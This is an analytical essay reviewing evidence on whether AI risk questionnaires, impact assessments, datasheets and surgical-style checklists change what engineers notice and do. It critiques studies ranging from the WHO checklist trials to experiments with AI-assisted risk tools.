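Government testers could be more independent than assessors invited by a company, but they have mostly needed the company's agreement to test a model before release. In late 2024, the US and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, under voluntary arrangements and with limited time. The institutes could run their own tests, which is a large improvement on reading the company's answers, but they couldn't make a company hand over a model or delay its launch.

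A model with all its safeguards on may refuse a dangerous request that it is able to fulfil, so a tester who has only that version can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguards are blocking it. The EU's Code commits companies to giving suitable independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning that the model produces before it answers. However, this commitment is part of the Code's rules on monitoring models after they reach the market. For testing before release, the Code normally calls for outside evaluators to take part, but a company can go without them if it explains in its report why an exception applies.

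OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before deployment. To check a company's answers properly, those institutions would need access to a version of the model with fewer safeguards, and to the model's reasoning, while the company could still delay the launch.

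## Why answering questions might change engineering work

Regulators and customers see only a small part of the work on an AI system, so much of a questionnaire's benefit would have to come from what engineers do while answering it. Donald Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things, Revised and Expanded Edition* describes forcing functions, which are design features that make people do something. One of them is the interlock, which makes people carry out steps in the right order. A microwave oven, for example, won't run until somebody closes the door, so the cook doesn't have to remember the rule, agree with it or know anything about radiation.

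People sometimes resist forcing functions. Interlocks that stopped a car from starting until the driver fastened the seat belt were very unpopular, as the designer Dan Lockton notes in *All posts filed under “Lock-in”*. According to the study guide SuperSummary, Norman warns that some people disable forcing functions that get in the way of normal use.

A team that dislikes a questionnaire can get past it by typing something, which is easier than tampering with a car to defeat its seat-belt interlock. A company could make its process harder to bypass by having its release software reject any model version without a test log. That would force the team to run a test, though it could still choose an easy one.

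### Four ways a question could change the work

A question can be useful without blocking anything, most simply by drawing attention to a risk. Suppose the engineers building the benefit-sorting tool have tested it only on typed claims, and a question about input formats reminds them that many claimants write by hand. To test whether questions have this effect, researchers could give the same system to two groups of engineers and show the questions to only one. If the questions work, that group should name more of the real risks. Both groups need the same amount of time, because half an hour of thinking would probably turn up some risks even without the questions. Researchers should also count how many risks missing from the form each group finds, since people with a list may stop looking when they reach the end of it.

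A team may notice a risk but not have time to investigate it. A question could also create a task, because the team can't answer it without running a new test. If the team received the form, ran a test on handwritten claims that wasn't in the project plan, and then wrote its answer, that would be evidence that the question prompted the test. If the team had already run the test the month before, the form would only have recorded existing work.

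The answer is also a record that others can hold the team to. If the team writes that a clerk will check a sample of the slow queue every morning, a claimant's lawyer can later ask to see the results. Most of the effect would come beforehand, when the person writing the answer anticipates that request and arranges the checks. If answers work this way, teams that expect outsiders to read them should do more checking than teams that don't, and lawyers, auditors and journalists should sometimes cite old answers when they question a team.

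Finally, a bad answer gives a reviewer grounds to delay the release. An answer such as "we have not tested handwritten claims" is a specific reason to wait, and is easier to defend against a launch date than a vague worry. If reviewers use answers this way, we would expect to find postponed launches, written reasons that cite particular answers, and changes to the system before launch. If reviewers approved a hundred forms in a row without sending any back, the review may have been a formality, or every team may have done excellent work.

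A form that nobody else reads could still draw attention to a risk or create a task. The other two effects need a reader, and they can make the form worse at drawing attention to risks. Engineers find more problems if they write down every worry, including half-formed ones, but a company lawyer may see the list as evidence for a future lawsuit and ask them to shorten it.

### When companies turn questions into paperwork

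The legal scholar Andrew Selbst, in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), expects a company's existing priorities, such as making money and avoiding liability, to shape the whole assessment process. Only the company knows enough about its system to assess it, so a law has to leave it some freedom over what to examine and how. The company will use that freedom in line with those priorities.

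Selbst relies heavily on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research into employment law. Edelman found that employers responded to ambiguous legal duties by setting up diversity offices and training courses. Many of these did little for workplace equality, but judges came to accept them as evidence that an employer was obeying the law. Something similar could happen with AI if a company opened a responsible AI office, made every team complete a form, and then cited the completed forms when a regulator asked about safety.

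Selbst thinks impact assessments have two goals, and that the first depends much more on a company's motives. That goal is to improve design by getting people to think about harms before they build. He expects this only in organisations "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance". The second goal is to document what developers decided and why, so that governments and the public can learn which design choices cause harm. He thinks this would make the assessments worthwhile whatever a company's motives, since lawmakers currently know so little that even incomplete records would help. He also hopes that conscientious companies will gradually lead the rest of the industry to follow their example.

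There is some evidence that business priorities can help too. Selbst cites Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who studied corporate privacy practices and argued that companies take privacy more seriously when they treat it as an ordinary business risk. An engineer may well get money for a handwriting test more easily by predicting expensive appeals than by talking about justice.

The claim about motives is hard to test because any result can be made to fit it. If a company fixes a fault after completing a form, we can say it felt a social obligation, and if it doesn't, we can say it only wanted to comply. A fairer test would rate companies on their behaviour before the duty to complete the form began, for example by how quickly they fixed faults that users reported, and then check whether the duty changed only the companies that rated well.

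People within a company also have different motives. An engineer who has worried about handwriting for months may finally get two weeks to test it because the form requires an answer, even if the manager only wants the form finished. Selbst accepts that companies aren't uniform, so his claim that better design depends on the organisation's motives is probably too strong.

Selbst may be too optimistic about documentation. Lawmakers learn very little from vague answers, and the most candid answers will tend to come from careful companies, which may have the fewest problems. He recognises that publishing the answers would encourage vagueness, and suggests that regulators could read them in private and publish what they learn. This would help protect trade secrets, but a company may be just as reluctant to admit a fault to a regulator that can fine it.

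He limits his argument to private companies and leaves government agencies for another discussion. An agency has no profits to protect, but it may still be under pressure to deploy a new system if it has a backlog to clear and a minister has already announced the system.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

Even a company that answers every question carefully could miss the harm that matters most. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue that an "impact" on a form is a substitute for a harm, chosen because an organisation can measure and act on it. For example, an environmental assessment may estimate the pollution in a river but not how many people will get ill from it. Whoever chooses the substitute therefore strongly influences which harms anyone looks for.

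Suppose the form for the benefit tool defines impact as the percentage of claims sent to the wrong queue. An error that takes up a few minutes of an officer's time then counts the same as one that leaves a claimant without money for three weeks. An update that removed ten errors of the first kind and added nine of the second would look like an improvement. If the form measured days of delay instead, the engineers would reject the update.

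Metcalf and colleagues give a much more serious example. In 2018 Facebook had a consulting firm assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, after critics accused it of playing a key role in a conflict that forced 650,000 Rohingya to flee to Bangladesh. The consultants worked through internationally recognised rights and reported impacts on security, privacy and free expression, among others. They mentioned genocide twice in their report, both times in connection with what Facebook had done or could do to help, and didn't mention the refugee crisis.

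This shows that an assessment can follow an accepted method and leave out the main harm. The assessment came after the violence, so the case doesn't show that a better definition would have changed Facebook's product. Facebook removed accounts linked to the Myanmar military, including its commander-in-chief's, which Metcalf and colleagues attribute to the combination of public pressure and the assessment. The assessment may therefore have contributed to some action despite its badly chosen categories.

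Every form needs substitutes for harm, since engineers can't run a test for "harm" in general. It matters how closely each substitute follows the harm, and this can be checked. The benefits department could collect a year of complaints from claimants and count how many describe something the form would have recorded as an impact.

A form can also be too narrow to allow the most basic objection, that a system should not be used at all. Selbst mentions a satirical paper in which Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin apply existing audit frameworks to an algorithm that selects elderly people to turn into food, and confirm that it is fair, accountable and transparent. A question about bias would only cover whether the algorithm selects people evenly.

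Outsiders can sometimes choose what to measure. Joy Buolamwini's Gender Shades project tested commercial face-analysis products and published their error rates for darker-skinned women. According to Metcalf and colleagues, a follow-up a year later found that the products in the original test were significantly less biased than a comparison group from other companies. This is good evidence that publishing test results can change engineering, even without a questionnaire. However, the companies knew which test they had failed, so some of the improvement may have been specific to that test.

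### What happened with checklists in surgery

Surgery provides much larger studies of whether set questions change what people do. The World Health Organization's (WHO's) surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include whether the patient has a known allergy and whether the sponge and needle count is complete.

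*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison across 101 hospitals, after the province decided to publish how often each hospital used a checklist.

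| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or procedures after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | Fell from 1.5% to 0.8% | Fell from 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | Fell from 11.0% to 7.0% | Fell from 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Help with adoption | A local leader, support from management, and training | Varied by hospital, with no compulsory team training |

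The checklist changed some of the work in the eight hospitals. The share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, and three hospitals changed where they gave antibiotics because delays were common on the wards. Supporters of questionnaires hope for something similar in engineering, with a question exposing a weakness and the organisation changing its process.

At one hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though staff carried out all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked about as often as before (for 94.1% of patients before the checklist and 94.2% after). The parts of the checklist that the researchers couldn't track, such as introductions and briefings, may have made the difference, or something other than the checklist may have.

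The study can't settle this because it had no comparison group without the checklist. Staff may have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room didn't account for the improvement, but staff could have known about the study without seeing an observer. The researchers had also told the local leader at each hospital about that hospital's weaknesses before introducing the checklist, so the checklist wasn't the only intervention.

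The Ontario result still leaves room for a worthwhile benefit. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% fewer deaths to 3% more, which rules out anything like the halving in the first study. If the whole measured fall was real and due to the checklist, the checklist prevented roughly 60 deaths in three months.

Atul Gawande, a surgeon who led the work on the checklist, offers several explanations for the difference in *When checklists work and when they don't*. He objects that the Ontario study included many operations that almost nobody dies from, such as eye surgery. It did, but deaths among patients who stayed in hospital fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, or about 8%, so the eye operations did not mask a large effect. He also thinks three months was too soon to measure the results. But his own team began collecting data in the first week of use, so the timing matters only if Ontario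 hospitals adopted the checklist much more slowly.

Gawande has a stronger argument that adoption was slower than reported, or barely happened. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but nobody watched to see what staff did. British hospitals also reported almost universal adoption, but Gawande says observers there found that staff followed the critical elements in only 9% of cases. In an editorial quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, the safety researcher Lucian Leape wrote that "it is not the act of ticking off a checklist that reduces complications", and thought that the Ontario teams probably hadn't really used it. This is plausible but remains a guess, and almost all the Ontario hospitals had run some kind of special programme or education to introduce the checklist.

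Another possibility is that Ontario's patients had less to gain. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes in its summary of the study that complications were rare there before the checklist. However, the Ontario researchers used administrative records, which may miss complications that the first study's full-time data collectors would have caught.

The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. Urbach, Dimick and colleagues (2019) debated the evidence in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, where Urbach and Dimick argued that the impressive results come from selected hospitals or patients. In South Carolina, for example, deaths fell by 22% in the hospitals that completed a training programme, which may have been the better-run ones, but didn't fall significantly across the whole state. At a Dutch hospital, patients did much better when staff completed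 the whole checklist, but a team rushing to save a dying patient is less likely to finish it. The only randomised trial they cited, in just two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths.

Haynes and Gawande replied by citing Scotland, where deaths after surgery fell by more than a third during a national safety programme that included the checklist. Patients who didn't have surgery showed no such improvement, so better hospital care in general probably doesn't explain the fall, though other parts of the programme might. Together, the studies suggest that a checklist can help when a hospital puts effort into using it, but that requiring hospitals to report its use may have little effect beyond the reporting itself.

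Introducing a checklist properly can take considerable effort. In AHRQ's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape describes a Michigan project to prevent infections from tubes in large veins. Each chief executive had to sign a commitment to take part, and the hospitals spent five months on training and other preparation, though people often credit the project's success to a simple checklist. Leape said that introducing the surgical checklist properly across one state might cost $10 million.

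### How far the comparison carries

The surgical studies are most useful as a warning that managers can raise completion rates without necessarily changing anything else. At a hospital in Croatia, the average completeness of surgical checklists rose from 78% to 95% after a letter from the director, meetings with department heads and an audit, according to *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* (2025). Checklist completeness is a measure of paperwork, as is the number of AI teams that have submitted an impact assessment.

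Risk questionnaires are unlikely to have effects as large as the surgical checklist's, because most items on the checklist confirm a step that doctors already know to take. If a patient hasn't had antibiotics to prevent infection, for example, a nurse can fetch them within minutes. A risk questionnaire asks engineers to find problems that nobody has identified yet, and fixing one might take months. The surgical team also answers aloud, together, just before acting, whereas an engineer may fill in a form alone, weeks before launch, with nobody there to notice a careless answer.

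These differences mostly make it harder for a questionnaire to change engineering work. A rule requiring a short list of well-understood steps had no clear effect across 101 hospitals, so a rule requiring long written answers about unknown risks shouldn't be assumed to work. But a single good question could matter more in AI, because an AI team may never have considered testing its system on handwriting, whereas most of the steps on the surgical checklist were already routine in many hospitals.

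A few of the surgical items resemble a risk questionnaire. Before the first cut, the surgeon describes any critical or unexpected steps, and the anaesthetist raises concerns about that patient. These conversations may be valuable, since complications fell at the hospital where the tracked steps changed little. But one hospital is weak evidence, and the studies don't separate the open items from the rest.

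Researchers would struggle to study AI questionnaires the way they have studied surgical checklists. Hospitals perform thousands of fairly similar operations and can count the deaths within 30 days, yet even a study of 200,000 procedures in Ontario left room for disagreement about the checklists' effect. A company might release five AI systems in a year, each with different users and different ways to cause harm. Comparing harm before and after the company adopted a questionnaire would reveal very little, so researchers have to look at earlier steps, such as which risks engineers notice and which tests they run.

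## Experiments on whether questionnaires change what developers notice

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave a datasheet to some engineers and not to others to test whether it helped them notice risks. The 23 participants, eight of them students, averaged three and a half years of experience. They planned a face-recognition system for an imaginary chain of jewellery stores, which wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, then recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour.

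Every engineer got a description of the project and 171 photographs to consider as training data. Boyd had picked the photographs so that about 89% appeared to show white people and 71% men. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also got a datasheet in which Boyd wrote that the website the photographs came from had mostly white and male users, and that the people in the photographs might not have agreed to have them published.

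The engineers worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with neutral questions about their plans and ending by asking directly whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

| When the engineer first mentioned an ethical problem | With a datasheet (11) | Without (12) |
|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
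| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The engineer who never mentioned a problem was also the only one who didn't open the datasheet.

Of the engineers with a datasheet, 64% raised a problem unprompted, compared with 33% of those without. The gap is large, but the groups were tiny, and Boyd reports no significance test. If datasheets made no difference, random assignment alone would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts).

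The recordings are more persuasive than the totals because four of the seven engineers raised their first problem while reading the datasheet. One of the other three joked about not caring while reading it, then reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs. The answer was no, and the engineer said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". Another engineer thought of bias while reading how the pictures had been sampled. The datasheet prompted six such moments, half of them during technical passages, so a question may not need to mention ethics to make people think about it.

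The datasheet did less to help engineers notice the skewed data itself. During the working session, five engineers with a datasheet and four without brought up biased training data. The timing may have narrowed this gap, since Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, when protests over the killing of George Floyd had put race and policing on many people's minds. Even so, one engineer without a datasheet, who knew about research on bias in face recognition, looked at the photographs and thought they were "almost uniformly distributed".

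### What the engineers did next

All four engineers who considered replacing the whole dataset had a datasheet. A split that lopsided would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. However, Boyd recorded more than ten kinds of proposal, and the most lopsided of ten results will often look impressive by chance. An engineer without a datasheet made the most drastic proposal, which was to consider stopping the project. Of the six engineers who wanted a person to check the system's output, four had no datasheet.

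Two engineers thought of digitally darkening photographs of white people. The engineer with a datasheet soon decided that this was "probably not a great idea", because facial features differ too. The engineer without one searched for ways to do it and planned to automate the process.

Engineers who noticed a problem often didn't act on it. Many were worried about privacy and consent, but only two of them considered doing anything about it.

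These engineers also read a datasheet in which Boyd had already found the answers and stated them candidly, whereas a developer who fills in a pre-deployment questionnaire has to find them. The experiment is therefore evidence about how datasheets help the next team, and only indirect evidence about how they affect the people who write them.

Boyd's interview is closer to a questionnaire. Of the twelve engineers who hadn't raised a problem while working, four did when Boyd asked about matters such as the limits of their model, and seven more did when Boyd asked directly about ethics. Some may have noticed the problem earlier and thought it was outside their task, but even they mentioned it only when asked. Boyd concludes that just asking could do a lot of good, but warns that engineers who are asked the same question at every meeting or on every form may eventually answer "no" out of habit.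 Boyd suggests asking at irregular intervals instead.

### Students who filled in a form

In March 2023, Johnson and Heidari split 38 students on an AI ethics course into teams of three or four. Each student played a machine-learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users. Each team had most of an 80-minute online class to complete the Canadian, Microsoft or US government form. Half the teams assessed an imaginary video chatbot that could talk about anything, and the other half a version that interviewed job applicants.

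The students answered the same questions before and after. Half of them changed their minds about which of seven values, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5. Of the 19 students who changed their concern rating, 15 became more concerned. The average rating for how much responsibility machine-learning experts had for dealing with the problems also rose, from 4.24 to 4.50.

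| Form | Students | Change in concern | Change in experts' responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 12 | +0.08 | +0.42 |
| Microsoft | 14 | +0.43 | +0.21 |
| US government | 12 | +0.42 | +0.17 |

Johnson and Heidari speculate that the Canadian form had the largest effect on responsibility because its sections on mitigation were the most thorough. They may be right, but a change of 0.08 among 12 students is only one point on one student's rating, so the figures are too fragile to rank the forms. They ran no significance tests and describe their numbers as suggestive.

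The bigger problem is that every student completed a form, so no group worked without one. The students were also taking a course on AI ethics and had spent much of a class discussing what could go wrong with a product, which might have raised their concern even without a form. Some of those who changed their most urgent value may have been undecided between two values from the start, and might have switched if someone had just asked them twice.

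The differences between forms are harder to explain away. After the exercise, five students who had used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping among their top concerns, and nobody with another form did. Several who had used the US form worried about how the general chatbot would affect children. Microsoft's form has a prompt about stereotyping, and the US form was the only one with a question about people under 18. A general discussion of AI risks would not have sorted the students' worries by form in this way. (The students did work in teams, so the five who mentioned stereotyping could have come from as few as two conversations.)

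Johnson and Heidari asked each student for three issues, so a student who added a new one usually had to drop an old one. The results therefore show that a form can change people's priorities, but not that it makes them aware of more risks. People using a form may also overlook risks that it leaves out. One student complained that no question on the Canadian form had made the team think about which groups the system might harm disproportionately.

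After completing the forms, students showed some signs of broader thinking. They raised issues that nobody had listed beforehand, including job losses and the need for audit trails. More of them also proposed a response to a problem, such as a way to check whether a recording was real, rather than only naming the problem.

The student who complained about the missing question on harmed groups was also confused by the Canadian form's points and wanted to see, after a first draft, "what alternative choices would result in a lower score". This was a reasonable request from someone trying to understand the scoring, but a department with a launch date might want the same feature just to lower its score.

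### When people misread the question

A questionnaire's wording may also misdirect people's attention. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) studied this at a company with more than 100,000 employees, where staff used a web questionnaire to work out how the EU's AI Act classifies particular systems. Researchers watched eleven people use it, each for a system from their own work, such as software that looks for fights in video from train cameras. Another 67 people then used a revised version alone.

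One question began "Is your AI system intended to" and listed the practices that the Act prohibits. Several people answered by imagining how somebody might misuse their system, which often led them to the wrong classification. That approach would have been right in the misuse section of Microsoft's form.

The term "safety component", which helps decide whether a system is high-risk, was harder still, because the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules define it differently. An engineer who knows the machinery rules could unknowingly apply the wrong definition. A mistake here matters more than one later in the form, because a team that wrongly decides its system isn't high-risk may never reach the questions about training data and testing.

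Ten of the first eleven participants answered a follow-up survey, and only half agreed they felt confident using the tool without help. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 had trouble with particular questions. Nine of them named the same question, which depended on something few engineers could be expected to know: whether any of about twenty EU product laws required an outside body to assess the system.

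The participants used the definitions and examples heavily. Only six of the 67 clicked to get an expert's contact details, yet in the survey they rated having an expert available more highly than any other kind of help. The few who needed an expert apparently needed one badly.

Schnitzer and colleagues report how difficult people found the questions and how confident they felt, but not how many of the 67 classified their systems correctly. The 46 who reported no trouble may therefore include some who misread a question without realizing it.

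### Prompts where engineers already work

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, changed where the prompts appear by building DocML, a tool that displays the headings of a model card beside the user's notebook. Data scientists often work in a notebook, a document in which they write code, run it and see the results. When users point at a heading, they see what belongs under it, and when they export the card, they get a reminder about any empty sections.

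Sixteen people who had shared models before took part, and half of them used the tool. Everyone learned about model cards beforehand, so the experiment tested the effect of the tool rather than the effect of learning about model cards. Each participant got a notebook and a poor model card that contradicted the notebook in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the documentation, then another 20 to build and document a new model.

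Three of the eight people with the tool wrote something about ethics, while none of the eight without it did. One described the sensitive information the model used and how it might affect two groups of people. The other two noted that the model used race and ethnicity. A split like this would occur by chance about 10% of the time. Because of a technical fault, one of the three couldn't use the tool until the end of the second task. Without that person, the result is two out of seven against none out of eight, which would occur by chance about 20% of the time.

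DocML didn't help people find mistakes. Those who had it corrected nine of the 24 planted contradictions (three per person), and those without it corrected ten. This is a little surprising, because the tool also links sections of the model card to the code they describe, and most participants used those links to navigate.

As in the classroom, people wrote about the topics in the headings. Without the tool, they mostly described how well the model performed. Noting that a model uses race is useful to a later reader, but it is a much smaller step than testing what happens when the model doesn't use race.

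### AI help with the answers

A language model can suggest risks that a tired or inexperienced team would miss. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of this kind of help in *PRIVY*. (They are not the Lee and colleagues who built CSIRO's question bank.) The researchers recruited 24 people who worked on AI products but weren't privacy experts, and assigned each of them one of two imaginary products, either an assistant that summarises online meetings or a feature for choosing who sees a social media post.

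Twelve participants used a plain template that explained 12 types of privacy risk. The other twelve followed the same steps with help from GPT-4.1, which suggested ways people might use the product and risks that might follow. Participants had to rate the relevance and severity of each suggested risk themselves before including it. For mitigations, GPT-4.1 offered only questions to think about, such as how to let students control the data a tutoring program keeps on them.

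Each participant had 40 minutes to describe three risks and propose mitigations. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"), without knowing which version had produced them.

| Statement | With AI | Template only | Odds of a higher rating with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 | 7 times |
| The risk could have a significant impact | 5.46 | 4.49 | 8 times |
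| The plan is effective against the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 | 6 times |
| The plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 | 5 times |

The last column converts the study's regression coefficients (1.95, 2.13, 1.76 and 1.65) into odds. All these differences were statistically significant. A gain of about one point moves the average risk from "slightly agree" to "agree".

The study is good evidence that AI help improves the answers, because participants were randomly assigned and the judges didn't know which version had produced each report. It doesn't show whether the plain template is better than nothing, because every participant used one version or the other. Experts rated the template group's plans 3.35 on average, closer to "slightly disagree" than to "slightly agree", so a form can lead people to relevant risks and still leave them with weak plans for dealing with them.

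Each participant saw only one version, and the two groups gave almost identical scores for usability (76 out of 100) and similar ones for usefulness. Participants were also more pleased with their plans than the experts were. They thought their mitigations would work for 56 of the 72 risks, while the experts' average rating across both groups was 3.86, just short of "slightly agree". This is a problem for self-assessment generally, because if people can't tell a good answer from a mediocre one, a company can't treat their satisfaction with a form as evidence that it works.

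It is also a reason to be cautious about results based on people's ratings of their own work. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built a tool that searches 2,034 past AI incidents for ones relevant to a new product, then uses AI to suggest how something similar might happen again and what could prevent it. They asked 21 students and researchers to draw a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, explore the incidents, and then revise the diagram if they wanted to.

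The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness, rigour and confidence. The effect sizes look very large, ranging from 0.47 to 0.95 in a chart but reaching 1.00, the maximum, in the text. However, a 1 on this scale means only that everyone whose rating changed moved in the same direction, even if they moved by a single point. When asked whether their revised approach was better overall, the participants gave a much more modest average of 3.62 out of 5. Tang and colleagues didn't adjust for running 11 tests. They also had no comparison group, which matters because most people who spend another hour on a plan will think they have improved it.

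The tool's "86.2% win rate" is how often GPT-4o preferred the incidents that *RiskLens* recommended to those from a simple text search (212 of 246 cases). Tang and colleagues had also used GPT-4o's relevance ratings to train the recommender, so the evaluation was not fully independent. One of the researchers checked 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. This is some reassurance about the search, but the comparisons did not test whether anyone's risk assessment improved.

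### When the AI joins a team

Most serious assessments need more than one person. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia first held five workshops with 28 people to design an AI helper for teams (*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, 2026). An early version offered unprompted ideas every few minutes, which people found intrusive and even patronising. The final version gave hints on request, sorted ideas into groups and looked up real incidents.

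Another 54 people then took part in ten workshops, half of them with the AI. Six teams considered a chatbot companion, and four considered a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants. Five people who worked in law or AI engineering rated each idea.

| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits, risks and mitigations listed | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |
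| Severity of the risks (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Effectiveness of the mitigations (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.40 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

For the chatbot, teams with the AI listed 48% more ideas and got better ratings on most measures, though not for originality. For the kidney system, the ratings hardly changed, apart from somewhat better mitigations and risks more specific to the system. (The text of the paper puts the increase in kidney ideas at 22%, but the counts in its results table work out at 41%.)

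Govers and colleagues suggest that current AI may be less useful where deep expertise matters. That is plausible, but they didn't select the raters for medical knowledge, so the raters might have given a shrewd point about transplants an average mark. The comparison also had only three teams on each side for the chatbot and two on each side for the kidney system. A single well-informed participant could have caused much of the difference, even though the raters scored hundreds of separate ideas.

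Two of the six chatbot teams started from a blank canvas. The other four used a set method, either tracing the product's consequences outwards in rings or imagining what a particular person would see, say and feel. Govers and colleagues found a clear advantage for the set methods and dropped the blank canvas from the kidney workshops. This is the closest these studies come to comparing people who have a structure to fill in with people who don't, but it also rests on very few teams.

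The teams mostly wanted to think of their own ideas first and turned to the AI when they got stuck or ran short of time. One participant said that under time pressure people became "less critical of what the tool said". A real team finishing its form in the week before a launch would be under the same pressure. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. These tended to be about what the model could do, while people thought more about long-term and social effects.

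AI help also made participants less anxious after discussing the chatbot (1.77 out of 5, against 2.47 without the AI), more confident about assessing risks, and more willing to recommend the product to a friend. The students in the classroom study, by contrast, had become more worried. Which reaction is more appropriate depends on the product. A list that pairs every risk with a mitigation is reassuring even before anyone has built the mitigations.

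It is also unclear how much of the noticing the engineers still do themselves. In the Privy study, some participants used the AI's text unchanged. One said they would never have thought of certain risks unaided but easily recognised them on the screen, and made a point of writing down their own ideas before looking at the AI's. Another thought less experienced colleagues might just accept whatever the AI suggested. This may not matter to a customer who reads the finished form, but if the purpose is to make engineers think, the AI may be doing that thinking for them. Lee and colleagues could have tested this by having both groups assess a second product without AI.

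### What a session of an hour or two can show

Almost all these experiments used invented products, so participants couldn't do the hardest part of answering a questionnaire, which is finding out how the system performs. An engineer who doesn't know how accurate a real system is for older users can measure it. The students' chatbot didn't exist, so no question could lead them to run a new test. Several complained that they had too little information, and one team "made a lot of assumptions" and carried on. The staff who classified their own systems under the AI Act had real products, but their questionnaire was about legal categories and didn't require them to test anything.

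The sessions also removed most of the reasons to ignore a risk. Participants had agreed to spend an hour or two, often for payment, and nobody was waiting for them to ship anything. One person in the Privy study could imagine a manager responding to the form by saying that privacy "is not our first priority". So even the good results only show what people can notice when they have time set aside for it. Participants were also using a form or tool for the first time, so the results don't show whether Boyd's habitual "no" sets in with repeated use.

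Larger groups would help test whether questionnaires change what developers notice. If datasheets raise the share of engineers who notice a problem from 33% to 64%, a study would need about 42 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. Boyd's groups had 11 and 12 people, and Bhat and colleagues' groups had eight each.

Finding out whether noticing risks leads to engineering work would take a different kind of study. A company with a hundred AI projects could randomly assign half the project teams to fill in the questionnaire and the other half to spend the same number of hours discussing risks however they liked. Three months later, someone who didn't know which teams had used the questionnaire could count the tests in the logs that weren't in the original plan.

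## What organisations report after using questionnaires

Several organisations have reported on using questionnaires with real systems, where a team can run a test or change the software.

### 107 assessments at a streaming company

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) analysed 107 assessments by teams at a large audio-streaming company and interviewed eight of its engineers, product leaders and liaison staff. They don't name the company, but it appears to be Spotify, where two of the five authors worked and a third had been a director.

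The form had more than two dozen questions about each system's purpose, data, links to other systems and possible harms to listeners and "creators" (musicians and podcasters). A trained representative helped each team complete it and then drew up a plan of work. The assessments covered many of the recommendation and personalisation systems that product teams considered most important, and some subscription systems.

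One unusually good question was whether the team had measured unequal outcomes for creators or listeners. A team that had done so described the test and its results, while a team that hadn't was supposed to describe the tests it needed and say roughly when it would run them, so answering "no" also took some work. Another good question was whether the team had changed anything to address potential harms and, if not, what it could do.

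The teams identified specific risks. Recommendations might be less relevant in countries where the service had just launched, because there was little data to train on. A fraud filter might flag genuine users and make them verify their accounts again. One system compiled an artist's work only if the artist had released a minimum number of tracks, which left out newer musicians.

Ashar and colleagues describe several kinds of work, but only some of it had clearly been done. They don't report how many teams had run a test, how many had changed a system, or how many of the planned tests took place.

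| Work | Status |
|---|---|
| Improving recommendations and search | Done, through projects that the assessments helped to set up |
| Cutting data use to what the product needed | Done |
| Adding safety mechanisms against unintended amplification of content | Done |
| Removing data or features from a model, or retraining it | A mixture of done, planned and merely possible |
| Testing and monitoring effects on demographic groups | A mixture of done, planned and merely possible |
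| Changing how editors choose or filter content | Suggested |

The first three rows are among the more direct claims by any company that an assessment process changed its products. But Ashar and colleagues don't trace any system from an answer on the form to a change in the software, so readers can't judge how large the changes were.

Counts of what teams did after filling in the form would have helped a great deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 teams wrote that they hadn't tested for unequal outcomes, and 25 of them ran a test within six months. Some of those teams would have done so anyway. If the company had introduced the form in stages, and 20 of 60 similar teams still waiting for it had also run a test in that time, then only about five of the 25 tests would be due to the form. Ashar and colleagues had no such comparison group, and a streaming company has commercial reasons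 to improve its recommendations and search even without a form.

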